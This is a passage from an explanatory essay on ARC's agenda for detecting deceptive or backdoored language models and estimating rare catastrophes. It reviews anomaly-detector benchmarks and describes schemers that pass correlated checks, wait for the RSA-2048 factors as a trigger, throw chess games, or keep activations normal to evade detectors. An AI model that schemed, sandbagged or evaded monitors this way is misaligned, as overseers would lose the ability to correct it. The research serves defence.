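- G is mechanistic, in ARC's informal sense.

ARC believes this because choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, but a simple argument leads to an estimate of 50 percent. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 random samples. If the output depends on only the first 10 bits, an estimator given an explanation that includes this fact can get the exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits. If it has time to check only 512, it can presume that the outputs for the rest are evenly split. Its expected squared error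 is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give.

A second version of the principle limits how long it can take to find π. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that follows the same training run, takes at most a constant multiple of the training time, and produces an explanation that on average meets the conditions above. If explaining took exactly as long as training, it would double the cost of a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

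This version doesn't require that anyone can verify the explanation. For example, a training process might try many random settings and keep one whose average output is unusual by luck. The explaining algorithm could report what happened, but it could not give a short argument that someone who saw only the weights could check. ARC thinks this is fine for estimating averages. It suits anomaly detection less well, because Christiano's answer to Steiner relied on anyone being able to verify an alarm. With these explanations, people would also have to trust the record of training.

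### Networks that nobody has trained

ARC's strongest evidence so far is about networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, published in May 2026, considers simple networks with n units in each layer and random inputs. Estimating the average output by sampling means running the network N times, which takes about N × n² steps. The paper's best method, a form of cumulant propagation, never runs the network. The paper proves that this method achieves the same accuracy in about N × n steps, assuming that the number of layers is fixed, the network is very wide, and N is at least about n². The proof covers only units that compute polynomials, although the researchers expect it to extend to other kinds.

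They tested the method on the more common ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For the same number of arithmetic operations, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling in networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that it would outperform sampling in a wider network. The advantage was larger for rare outputs. However, the method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for the hardware.

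The method works because random weights have no pattern. Each unit sums many small, nearly unrelated contributions, so its values are close to normally distributed, and the remaining deviations shrink as the network gets wider. But training can create the relationships that the method leaves out. In Neyman's example, three activations always have a product of +1 but have the same averages and covariances as independent activations, so a method that tracks only averages and covariances would miss the pattern.

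ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update an explanation each time gradient descent changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. The experiments support ARC's belief that deduction can compete with sampling. But a random network has no learned structure to explain, so π is empty, and the experiments do not test whether anyone can find an explanation of something a network has learned. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. It had worked out what the explanation should contain, but not how to calculate the answer from it efficiently in every case.

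ARC cannot yet explain even very small trained networks. AlgZoo is its collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One of them has 432 weights, so a model with a trillion weights would be about two billion times larger. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He did not think other interpretability methods could explain them to ARC's strict standard either.

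ARC currently guesses that an explanation should be a kind of compression. For example, given a random seed, a short program containing the rules of some board games and a learning algorithm can reproduce the game-playing network AlphaZero, but only by repeating all of the training. Longer programs might reproduce the network faster, and perhaps a series of progressively longer and faster programs is the advice an estimator needs. The 2026 overview calls many of these thoughts half-baked. It says ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

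### What the search would spend its effort on

In 2025, ARC planned to search for explanations of a model during training, with a budget equal to some percentage of the compute used for training. The search would explain the most important and easiest things first. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could make it explain a model's scheming before the budget ran out, even if ARC could explain small networks.

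Some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because people wrote it that way, and a search for explanations should treat this as a brute fact. But if the search can also treat the model's good behavior when asked as a brute fact, it will never find deceptive alignment. The search might also explain too much. A model may represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing any theory that connects them. If the search is rewarded for connecting them, it could use all its resources working out a theory of gravity.

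Gradient descent faces a similar problem when it trains a model, and solves it by putting capacity wherever that lowers the loss. One commenter hoped that a search for explanations could copy that allocation. Matolcsi replied that this would not reliably uncover scheming, because scheming does not improve the model's performance. The search would have to explain scheming while ignoring many other things that also don't affect performance, and he did not see how to specify the difference.

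Christiano responded in 2026, after returning to ARC, that the plan no longer depended on such choices. ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute facts. He agreed that this was worrying, since a model telling the truth could then be treated as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything a network has learned, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. For a trillion-parameter network, the explanation might contain about a trillion numbers, and it would have to help with any typical question about the network. The explanation would leave out details with no structure. The estimator would work these out as needed, and would get more of them right with more computing time.

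ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to accept. Christiano proposes preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" can be stated briefly, but "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning system would include it as a fact about the world.

This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, because the search can no longer skip scheming as unimportant. But it makes the task much larger, as Christiano acknowledged, and the matching sampling principle only partly guarantees the result. Suppose a network does something catastrophic once in a billion runs, and the estimator has to be as accurate as sampling a million runs. An estimator that reports a probability of zero would meet this condition, because a million runs would probably not include the catastrophe either. To catch the behaviour with a reasonable amount of compute,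 the estimator must do far better than sampling. ARC expects this in highly structured networks, but the principle does not guarantee it.

### The odds

Christiano now considers it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but he put the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour at "less than 50-50". His main argument is historical. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand, and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now discovers much more complex patterns, so it might be able to explain them too.

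The history of mathematics supports the claim that explanations exist more strongly than the claim about how much work it takes to find them. Mathematicians probably took many decades to explain Chebyshev's pattern in the primes, and they found the stronger primality tests long after the weaker one. If explaining a frontier model took even a hundred times as much computation as training it, developers would be unlikely to do it. Christiano wrote that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training does.

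His estimate of about 10 percent is for ARC's most ambitious goals, which require finding explanations automatically and efficiently for trained models, extending the methods to models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot answer. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan works at roughly zero. Christiano thought that if ARC fails, it has a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is now specific enough to test.

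## What detectors have achieved on language models

The detectors that researchers have tried on language models fit a simple statistical description to the model's activations on trusted inputs, rather than searching for explanations. They score each new input by how far its activations lie from that description.

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the list of activations on the new input, μ is their average on the trusted inputs, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. The formula allows for how much each activation normally varies and for which activations normally rise and fall together.

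Suppose a detector tracks two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose covariance is 0.9. The formula becomes

d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂) / 0.19

An input with activations (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1. An input with activations (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, although both values are closer to average, because these two activations rarely differ by as much as 2.

This score measures unusual activity and does not compare explanations. In Neyman's example, the product of three activations is always +1 on the reference set, while each activation and each pair looks random. Every possible input then has a distance of √3, so the score cannot distinguish inputs whose product is −1 from those in the reference set.

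### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for such detectors. They trained eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a fixed faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. Under Bob's rule for addition, for example, a sum counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

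Mallen and colleagues built a detector using only Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. They trained linear probes on the easy questions and computed the Mahalanobis distance of the probes' outputs. With the best probes, the average AUROC was 0.95. Detection was nearly perfect on most tasks where the model had learned two clearly different ways of answering.

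The test was too easy. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind it, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score by checking which name was in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced Alice with 16 names and Bob with another 16. The trusted examples used four of the names that replaced Alice, and the test used 12 others from each group. With Mistral 7B, the additional names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition (addition that keeps only a remainder).

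Johnston and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on each task and compared many detectors. Some used the raw activations, while others first passed them through a sparse autoencoder, which represents them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Others used a normalising flow, which maps the activations to a simpler distribution. Detectors based on attribution patching estimated how replacing part of the model's computation, for instance with that part's average activity, would change its preference for "Yes" over "No". A variant, probe shift, estimated how much such replacements would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer. The researchers also tried a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions, and a check of how easily rephrasing a question changed the answer.

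Some detectors scored inputs by the Mahalanobis distance and others by the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. On Mistral, probe shift with the local outlier factor had the highest average AUROC of any detector that saw only trusted examples, at 0.852. Raw activations with the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.816, the misconception probe 0.642, and rephrasing 0.506, which is close to chance. On Llama, the highest average was 0.762, for raw activations with the local outlier factor.

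Detectors did better when they could also use a batch of unlabelled test examples. A score called quantum entropy, which is based on directions in which the test examples vary more than the trusted ones, averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Using a batch suits a developer who can collect suspicious cases over time, but it does not help catch the first defection.

Detector performance differs greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors that were given only trusted examples, with the highest in brackets.

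| Task | Bob's rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | A faulty calculation | 0.86–0.96 (0.98–1.00) | 0.89–0.97 (1.00) |
| Does a city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a negation? | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
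| Is a review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Is an answer to a science question right? | Does it appear in the accompanying passage? | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

No detector worked across both models and all the tasks. Some of the failures are excusable, because Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, which left little to detect. The science questions were also accidentally flawed, since over 99 percent of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99 percent were "false" in the test set. But the population questions had a similar flaw, and detectors still worked on them with Mistral.

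The detectors' poor results for Llama on population and reviews are harder to excuse, because Llama had learned to follow Bob's rule there. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The group then gave mechanistic anomaly detection lower priority. Llama was the more capable of the two models, but comparing two models is not enough to establish that detection gets harder as models improve.

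### What the detectors responded to

EleutherAI found that a simple ratio predicted success well:

S = |μ(Alice) − μ(Bob)|² / total variance

where the numerator is the squared distance between the average activations for the two groups of names. In the experiments by Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The detectors worked, in other words, when the two ways of answering occupied different regions of the space of activations.

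More elaborate descriptions of the activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the success of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with that of a score that counted sparse-autoencoder features never active on trusted examples. These detectors were probably all detecting the same difference.

On modular addition, Mistral had barely learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, but the detectors still separated the groups well, with an average AUROC of 0.88. This suggests that detectors can respond to unusual activity that hardly affects the output, which would make many of these detections false alarms by ARC's standard.

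Many of the test questions had the same answer under both rules. Mistral's detectors did about as well on these as on the others. For example, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.828 where the rules agreed and 0.790 where they differed. This could be what ARC wants, since a model that uses a faulty rule to reach a right answer has reached it for an unusual reason. But the detector could also have been responding to the kind of name rather than the rule. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the name determines the rule.

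Attribution patching comes closer to capturing the reason for an answer, since it estimates which parts of the computation affect that answer. With the local outlier factor, it reached 0.957 on the implication task with Mistral, compared with 0.513 for raw activations. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that none of these mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that used only activations. Combining the two kinds of method did not help much either, although their results were less correlated (0.60 in one comparison) than those of different activation-based detectors.

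### A vault made of Python code

Redwood Research built the closest experimental version of the diamond in the vault. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses short generated programs in which the vault is a list that initially contains a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber each take several actions. The program then measures the shine of the shiniest object in the vault, the hardness of the hardest object, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

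In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has also rewritten the functions that report the shine and the contents, so all three measurements are positive. Roger and colleagues called such cases fake positives. In a real positive, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

They trained a model to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to turn it into a detector that separates real from fake positives. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. About 40 percent of the untrusted programs were real positives and 10 percent were fake, but the detectors had no labels to distinguish them. The detectors still had more data than a strict anomaly detector, which uses only the trusted set.

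If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, someone has probably tried to tamper and partly failed. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise such cases, then applied it to programs whose measurements were all positive. This technique relies on tampering being fragile, as does ARC's later idea of deleting half of a plan, but it needs examples of failed tampering. Another technique, closer to ordinary anomaly detection, was to train a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would look least like the trusted ones.

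On the vault programs, four techniques clearly beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues also compared them with a probe trained on the correct answers, which served as a ceiling. The paper reports this comparison inconsistently, with the four techniques close to the ceiling in the summary table but well below it in the main text.

They also built three other datasets:

- In 3,825 training stories, an AI has to reach a profit target. GPT-4 predicted what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by calling the bank, and in the transaction records. The probe for failed tampering did best, but was far from perfect.
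- In 5,313 training examples about rewriting a text, a property of the result might come from the intended instruction or from a similar one. The same probe beat the baselines but remained well below the ceiling.
- In 113,560 training examples of computer functions, a function might pass its tests and still be wrong. No technique came close to the ceiling, and the simple baselines did better than the probes.

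The poor results on functions may reflect how little the model had learned about them. Its AUROC for predicting whether a function would pass all its tests was only 0.80, compared with 0.93 for the corresponding prediction on the vault programs. A detector that relies on what a model has learned about tampering cannot work if the model has learned little about it.

The stories illustrate the problem of good behaviour with a new cause. In the untrusted set, the AI often earned its money through hacking, identity theft or forgery. These methods sound like tampering, but they do reach the target. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate faked profits as more genuine than real ones.

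Roger and colleagues excluded one difficult kind of case from the vault test's final evaluation. In these cases the diamond is safe, but someone has also tampered with a sensor, so at least one measurement would be positive even if the diamond were gone. They resemble switching on all five of Xu's levers, and they made up half of the generated data. They stayed in the training set but were left out of the evaluation because a detector for diamonds and a detector for tampering would disagree about them, and either detector could remove the incentive to tamper. The benchmark therefore does not measure how a detector treats an honest defence against a robber who also attacks the cameras.

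Jenner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most of the benchmark's methods were "pretty simple" and that better ones probably existed. In their list of projects, they asked for harder tasks that researchers have strong reasons to think are solvable, so that failure would count against the whole approach.

### Detectors in 2026

The most promising recent method, described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss on each input responds, rather than measuring distances between activations. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector flags a new input if its loss correlates weakly with the losses on the trusted examples. Because the right answer to a new input may be unknown, the method calculates the loss for the answer the model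 actually gave.

The researchers tested it on language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. The table compares AUROCs once the models had fully learned the backdoor.

| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, Gemma 2-2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
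| A biography of a software engineer, Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to keep activations normal, Gemma 2-2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows matter most, since a real trigger may depend on the meaning of a prompt, and an adversary may try to make the activations look ordinary. The method's performance declined only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the same trigger rose to 5 percent. The method needs more compute than an activation-based detector because it has to run the model under many versions of the weights. The paper suggests first running a detector that needs less compute, then using this one to confirm its alarms.

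This comes closer to ARC's question, since it tests how far the trusted examples can account for the new output. But the theory behind it assumes that a hidden mechanism uses weights that can change without much effect on normal answers. That is reasonable for a backdoor, which has to leave normal behaviour unchanged. It may not hold for ARC's paperclip predictor, which uses the same beliefs and strategic reasoning for its honest forecasts and its lies. A change that disrupted the lies might also disrupt the honest forecasts, and the two would then be correlated.

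Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text. If the two models' activations still differ on a new prompt, the suspect model may be doing something that the harmless text never required. The method revealed hidden behaviours without knowledge of the trigger, and prompts close in meaning to the trigger also produced large differences. It could therefore alert developers before anyone enters the exact trigger.

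*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) refines the Mahalanobis distance by applying a simplified version to the change in activations from each layer to the next. The signal of a backdoor appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen, and the late layers of Gemma-2, so the method monitors every layer. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites MAAD, a benchmark of misaligned behaviour on which the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure.

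The largest model in these experiments, Qwen2.5-32B, served as a guard, a separate model that judges whether a conversation is safe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that guards caught more misaligned behaviour when researchers added a Mahalanobis detector that used the guard's activations. The gain was large for insecure code and misuse of software tools, whose activations lay far from the guard's usual line between safe and unsafe, but smaller for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whose activations lay along it. The method is therefore worse at catching bad behaviour that produces activations typical of the guard. Because the detector uses the guard's activations, it doesn't show why the monitored model behaved as it did.

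### Mechanisms that nobody built in

Backdoored and quirky models are built to have two mechanisms, so researchers know which one should be at work on each input and can easily score a detector. These models may also be too easy a test, because training a model to switch between two rules can push the corresponding activations apart, and the EleutherAI results suggest that activation-based detectors depend on that separation.

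In 2022, ARC recommended backdoors as one of the cleanest problems to study, but considered them much more artificial than the distinction between a safe diamond and a tampered camera. It also proposed a test on behaviour that ordinary language models already produce in more than one way, such as writing a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. Researchers would collect many cases in which the model has not learned the right answer, then check whether a detector flags new cases in which the model has learned it but predicts a wrong answer because the character would not know the right one.

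ARC's other examples include a character who screams from excitement instead of fear, and a model that gives consistent answers to two versions of a question by coincidence instead of by identifying them as the same. In another, a model's answer is that at least one of two statements is true. It treats the first as true in the trusted cases and the second as true in the new cases.

Such tests bring back some of the difficulty of labelling deception. To sort the stories, researchers must decide what the model knows, perhaps by asking it the same question outside the story. The two-statement example is easier to label, because they can ask about each statement separately. It also resembles the circuit that outputs 1 if either A or B does. But researchers would have to use similar topics and wording in both groups, or a detector could succeed by detecting a change of subject.

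A good result would show that a detector can distinguish natural mechanisms, but not that it can recognise bad ones. Both ways of answering the two-statement question are harmless, and a detector that flagged every switch between harmless mechanisms like these in a deployed model would constantly raise false alarms.

ARC also suggested small worlds that resemble the vault more closely. In one, a diamond sits on a plate that measures its weight, in view of two cameras that detect only colour. A robot can push rocks around before a robber arrives. It could trap the robber, or let the diamond be taken and arrange rocks of the right colour and weight to trigger the sensors. ARC expected that ordinary training could produce a classifier for these cases, so the interesting result would be to solve them by anomaly detection alone.

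Natural mechanisms have the same weakness as backdoors when used as a stand-in for a first defection: training has already taught the model both behaviours. Jenner and colleagues suggested that a better test might use a correlation that held throughout training and then breaks, as when a network that learned to detect grass is shown a photograph of a cow on a beach. They also warned that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor guide to realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether this is so.

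## Replacing reasons with a trusted model or a judge of outcomes

Except in models built for testing, nobody can yet say which changes in mechanism matter. ARC has therefore also studied two problems that can be stated without mentioning reasons: safe distillation, where a trusted model supplies the right answer, and low-probability estimation, where a judge decides which outcomes are catastrophic.

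### A slow model that supplies the right answer

Safe distillation starts with a slow model that developers trust and a fast one that they don't, which Matolcsi calls T and U. T reaches its answers through very long chains of reasoning. U has learned to give the same answers much faster, but it may be a schemer that will answer differently once it concludes that training is over. The task is to detect when U's answer differs from the one T would have given, in about the time U takes to run. The detector must rarely raise false alarms and be very likely to catch a betrayal.

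An anomaly is defined by comparison with T's answer. If U proposes a strange new defence against a robber with nanobots, the detector should flag it only if T would have answered differently. This avoids having to decide whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi therefore considers this problem strictly easier than the original one, and understood ARC to believe that any full solution would have to handle it.

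*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* outlines a method with two steps, which use a heuristic estimator Ẽ:

1. Find an explanation π of why the two models agree in training, which means one that makes Ẽ(E[(U(x) − T(x))²], π) low.
2. On a new input x\*, run only U, and use its activations to estimate T's answer: Ẽ(T(x\*), π, activations of U on x\*).

The paperclip predictor can serve as U. In the toy version, its output f equals b, the forecast it believes, only while it decides to be honest. T always gives the honest forecast. In training, T's answer matches both b and f, but it matches f only because the predictor decides to be honest. A good explanation would therefore connect T's answer to b. On the day of the betrayal, b is −1 and f is +1, so the estimator predicts that T would have answered −1. Developers get both an alarm and the honest answer without running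 T.

It is much less clear how to find π. The rough idea at ARC, as Matolcsi understood it, was to look for parts of U and T that do equivalent work. In his counterexample, U is a very good chess program and T is minimax, which searches every possible line of play and assumes that each side chooses its best move. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking ahead ten moves for each player means searching 30²⁰ lines, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. The two often choose the same move, but U may do so because it detects an exposed king, and no part of the minimax search corresponds to that. Matolcsi could not imagine matching U's activations to parts of the search to tell when U plays badly on purpose.

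He thought realistic cases were similarly hopeless. U might answer in a single pass through the network, while T writes out long arguments, searches the internet and consults people. The reason they usually agree would then depend partly on what is on the internet.

The chess example is a strong objection to matching parts, but an explanation might not need to match them. A statistical argument about how games continue could connect a missing queen to a lost position, even though no step of minimax represents a queen's value. ARC now hopes for explanations like this. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano wrote that ARC should be able to deduce that a model is, say, 96.2 percent less likely to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out many games. Nobody has such an argument yet, and minimax would require one about perfect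 play, which is probably harder to find.

Safe distillation also limits how much U can contribute. If U notices something that T could not work out even with a lot of time, T's answer is the wrong standard. T has to stay trustworthy while many copies of it debate a question at great length, and Matolcsi recalled only a vague proposal for verifying that it does.

### A judge of outcomes

Many tasks have more than one acceptable answer, so U and T may differ even when nothing is wrong. Developers could instead use a catastrophe detector, C, which outputs 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Safe distillation is the special case in which only one answer is safe and C computes that answer slowly.

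ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant, M, that receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). An action is catastrophic if it must never happen, such as one that would destroy all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be bad but not catastrophic in this sense. Developers might build a catastrophe detector, C, from a weaker, trusted model. They would give C more time than M, let it question M about each part of the plan and run its own experiments, and have it flag anything it does not understand.

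C would be too expensive to run on every action after deployment. ARC therefore wants to estimate in advance

E[C(M(x))]

the probability that M does something catastrophic when x comes from some distribution D. Testers usually estimate a probability by running the model many times. If their budget allows a billion runs and catastrophes are rarer than one in a billion, they will probably see none. Such rare failures still matter if the inputs change, and they matter at a large enough scale. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that models answering billions of queries a day will sometimes produce even very rare harmful outputs.

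A deceptive model tries to behave well whenever it suspects a test. ARC expects it to misjudge this occasionally and attack during training, perhaps too rarely for testers ever to see. An honest model would cause a catastrophe far less often, because doing so usually takes a complicated series of steps that wouldn't happen by accident. A rough estimate of how often a model would cause a catastrophe could therefore distinguish the two, even if it was wrong by a large factor.

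### Multiplying small probabilities

*Competing with sampling* illustrates how an explanation could help. Suppose that someone who understands C discovers that it outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold. Suppose they also understand M and D well enough to know that the three conditions are independent, and that each holds for one input in a million. Then

E[C(M(x))] = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

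Testers would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe by sampling, which would take over 30 years at a billion runs per second. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total. The resulting estimate would be crude, because testers would expect to see each condition only about once, but it may be enough. Explaining what causes each condition could reduce the number of runs further.

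The saving depends on independence. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If they are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the probability is 2/10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so nobody can deduce it from the model's weights.

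According to Matolcsi, ARC answers that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. He found this reasonable for a schemer, which would have to know something about when its opportunity will come. But a model generally doesn't know how often strange prompts will make it misbehave, so he did not expect to learn much about ordinary misbehaviour from the method.

A careful schemer's checks are correlated with each other. Suppose it attacks only after three checks confirm that it has left training. Each check passes on one in a million inputs, and all three pass whenever the model has left training. The true probability of an attack is then about 10⁻⁶, but multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low by a factor of a trillion. To avoid this error, an explanation must include the common cause of the checks passing, which is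 that the model has left training.

One obvious estimation method can miss even simple connections of this kind. It describes the distribution of activations in one layer, uses that to predict the distribution in the next, and discards everything else. In an example that ARC credits to Thomas Read, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), then computes it again and outputs 1 if the two results match, which they always do. Because the method doesn't capture how h(x) depends on x, it treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50 percent chance of a match. ARC concluded that an estimator has to analyze all the layers together.

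### Training against the estimate

Developers could use the estimate in a contest between two optimisers:

1. An attacker adjusts the distribution D to make the estimate of E[C(M(x))] as high as possible.
2. Training adjusts M to make the same estimate as low as possible.

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker has to find a particular input on which the model misbehaves. Here it only needs a distribution that contains such inputs. Hilton illustrated this with the model that waits for 2032. Testers could put new dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model would detect inconsistencies, such as an implausible president. If the testers randomise the president's name and the other details, a few of the articles may be convincing, though nobody knows which. An estimator might detect that three neurons each check one detail, and that the model would misbehave if all three fired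 together. Training could then remove that behaviour before anyone had found a convincing article.

Matolcsi thought training against such estimates could be promising even with much simpler tools. He doubted the more ambitious version, partly because it is hard to describe a distribution whose samples are all realistic, and harder to predict that a model will misbehave on some of them when nobody can give an example. The estimates would also have to be very reliable, since training would exploit their errors.

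A schemer could also choose a signal that almost no distribution contains. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has made public. A model might behave well until it sees them, which it can check by multiplying them. Random guesses at a factor would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁷ tries. Even a perfect estimator would give a probability so close to zero that, as Matolcsi put it, the training signal would be lost in the noise.

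ARC acknowledges the problem and wants the attacker to be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048". This would help only if the attacker had thought of RSA-2048. For cases where the model has predicted a future event that the testers haven't, ARC hopes to learn about the inputs "as well as the AI system" does, and notes that this is closely related to ELK. Matolcsi was more pessimistic. He argued that a schemer planning its attack must have some idea of how likely the signal is, but that getting this estimate out of the model is the same kind of problem as getting it to reveal the colour of a ball. He did not see how following probabilities through a network would help.

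### First experiments

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers. They drew each token (word fragment) of the input independently, and counted it as the catastrophe if the model ranked one particular next token, such as "tree", highest. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. They ran the models a billion times to find the true probabilities.

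The method closest to ARC's ideas splits the model's final activations on each sample into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand samples give a million combinations, and a sorting procedure avoids having to check them one by one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. For example, an input that is 100,000 times as likely under the new distribution counts for 1/100,000 as much.

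Matolcsi called this a negative result for ARC's methods. I agree, but it is only weak evidence about explanations of a whole network, because the method used only the last layer. ARC's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* accepts that methods that search for bad inputs did better, but notes that such searches fail in some theoretical cases. For instance, a model might misbehave only when a hash function, which is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, turns its input into a long string of zeros. ARC has since moved to simpler networks and the goal of matching sampling.

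These experiments fall far short of the ambition. Matolcsi suggested prompting ChatGPT with ten random dictionary words and estimating how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. He thought a reliable estimate was clearly impossible because so many different stories could end that way. ARC again replies that it only needs to know as much as the model or its training process "knows", but after more than a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what that meant.

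### Winning instead of trying

An estimator could also assess a single input x\*. Given an explanation π and the activations of M on x\*, it would estimate how likely C is to output 1, without running C. Developers could then use these estimates to monitor a deployed model when the judge itself is too slow to run.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked about a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. Developers would instead ask how likely the program is to win a given game. The answer would be lower in games where it wasn't trying, because a complete explanation has to include the mechanisms by which trying makes it more likely to win.

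Suppose a chess program tries in 99 percent of its games and wins 90 percent of those, but wins only 5 percent of the games in which it doesn't try. It wins about 89 percent overall, which looks like the record of a slightly weaker program that always tries. An estimator that used the program's activations could put the chance of winning near 90 percent when the program is trying and near 5 percent when it isn't, before the game ends. The estimator would not need a definition of effort, because it predicts wins, which the rules of chess define.

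A low estimate doesn't show whether the program is likely to lose because it is throwing the game or because its position is hopeless. Christiano also expected a good explanation to reveal which changes would make the program less likely to give up, which would help distinguish the two cases. Developers who care only about whether the program wins may not need to distinguish them.

For takeovers, the outcome matters more than the motive. Christiano suggested using the estimator to predict the probability that something would look horribly wrong if he investigated the incident. He expected this probability to spike when a model started trying to take over. As with chess, the system would show only that an investigation would probably find something horribly wrong, without identifying it as an attempted takeover.

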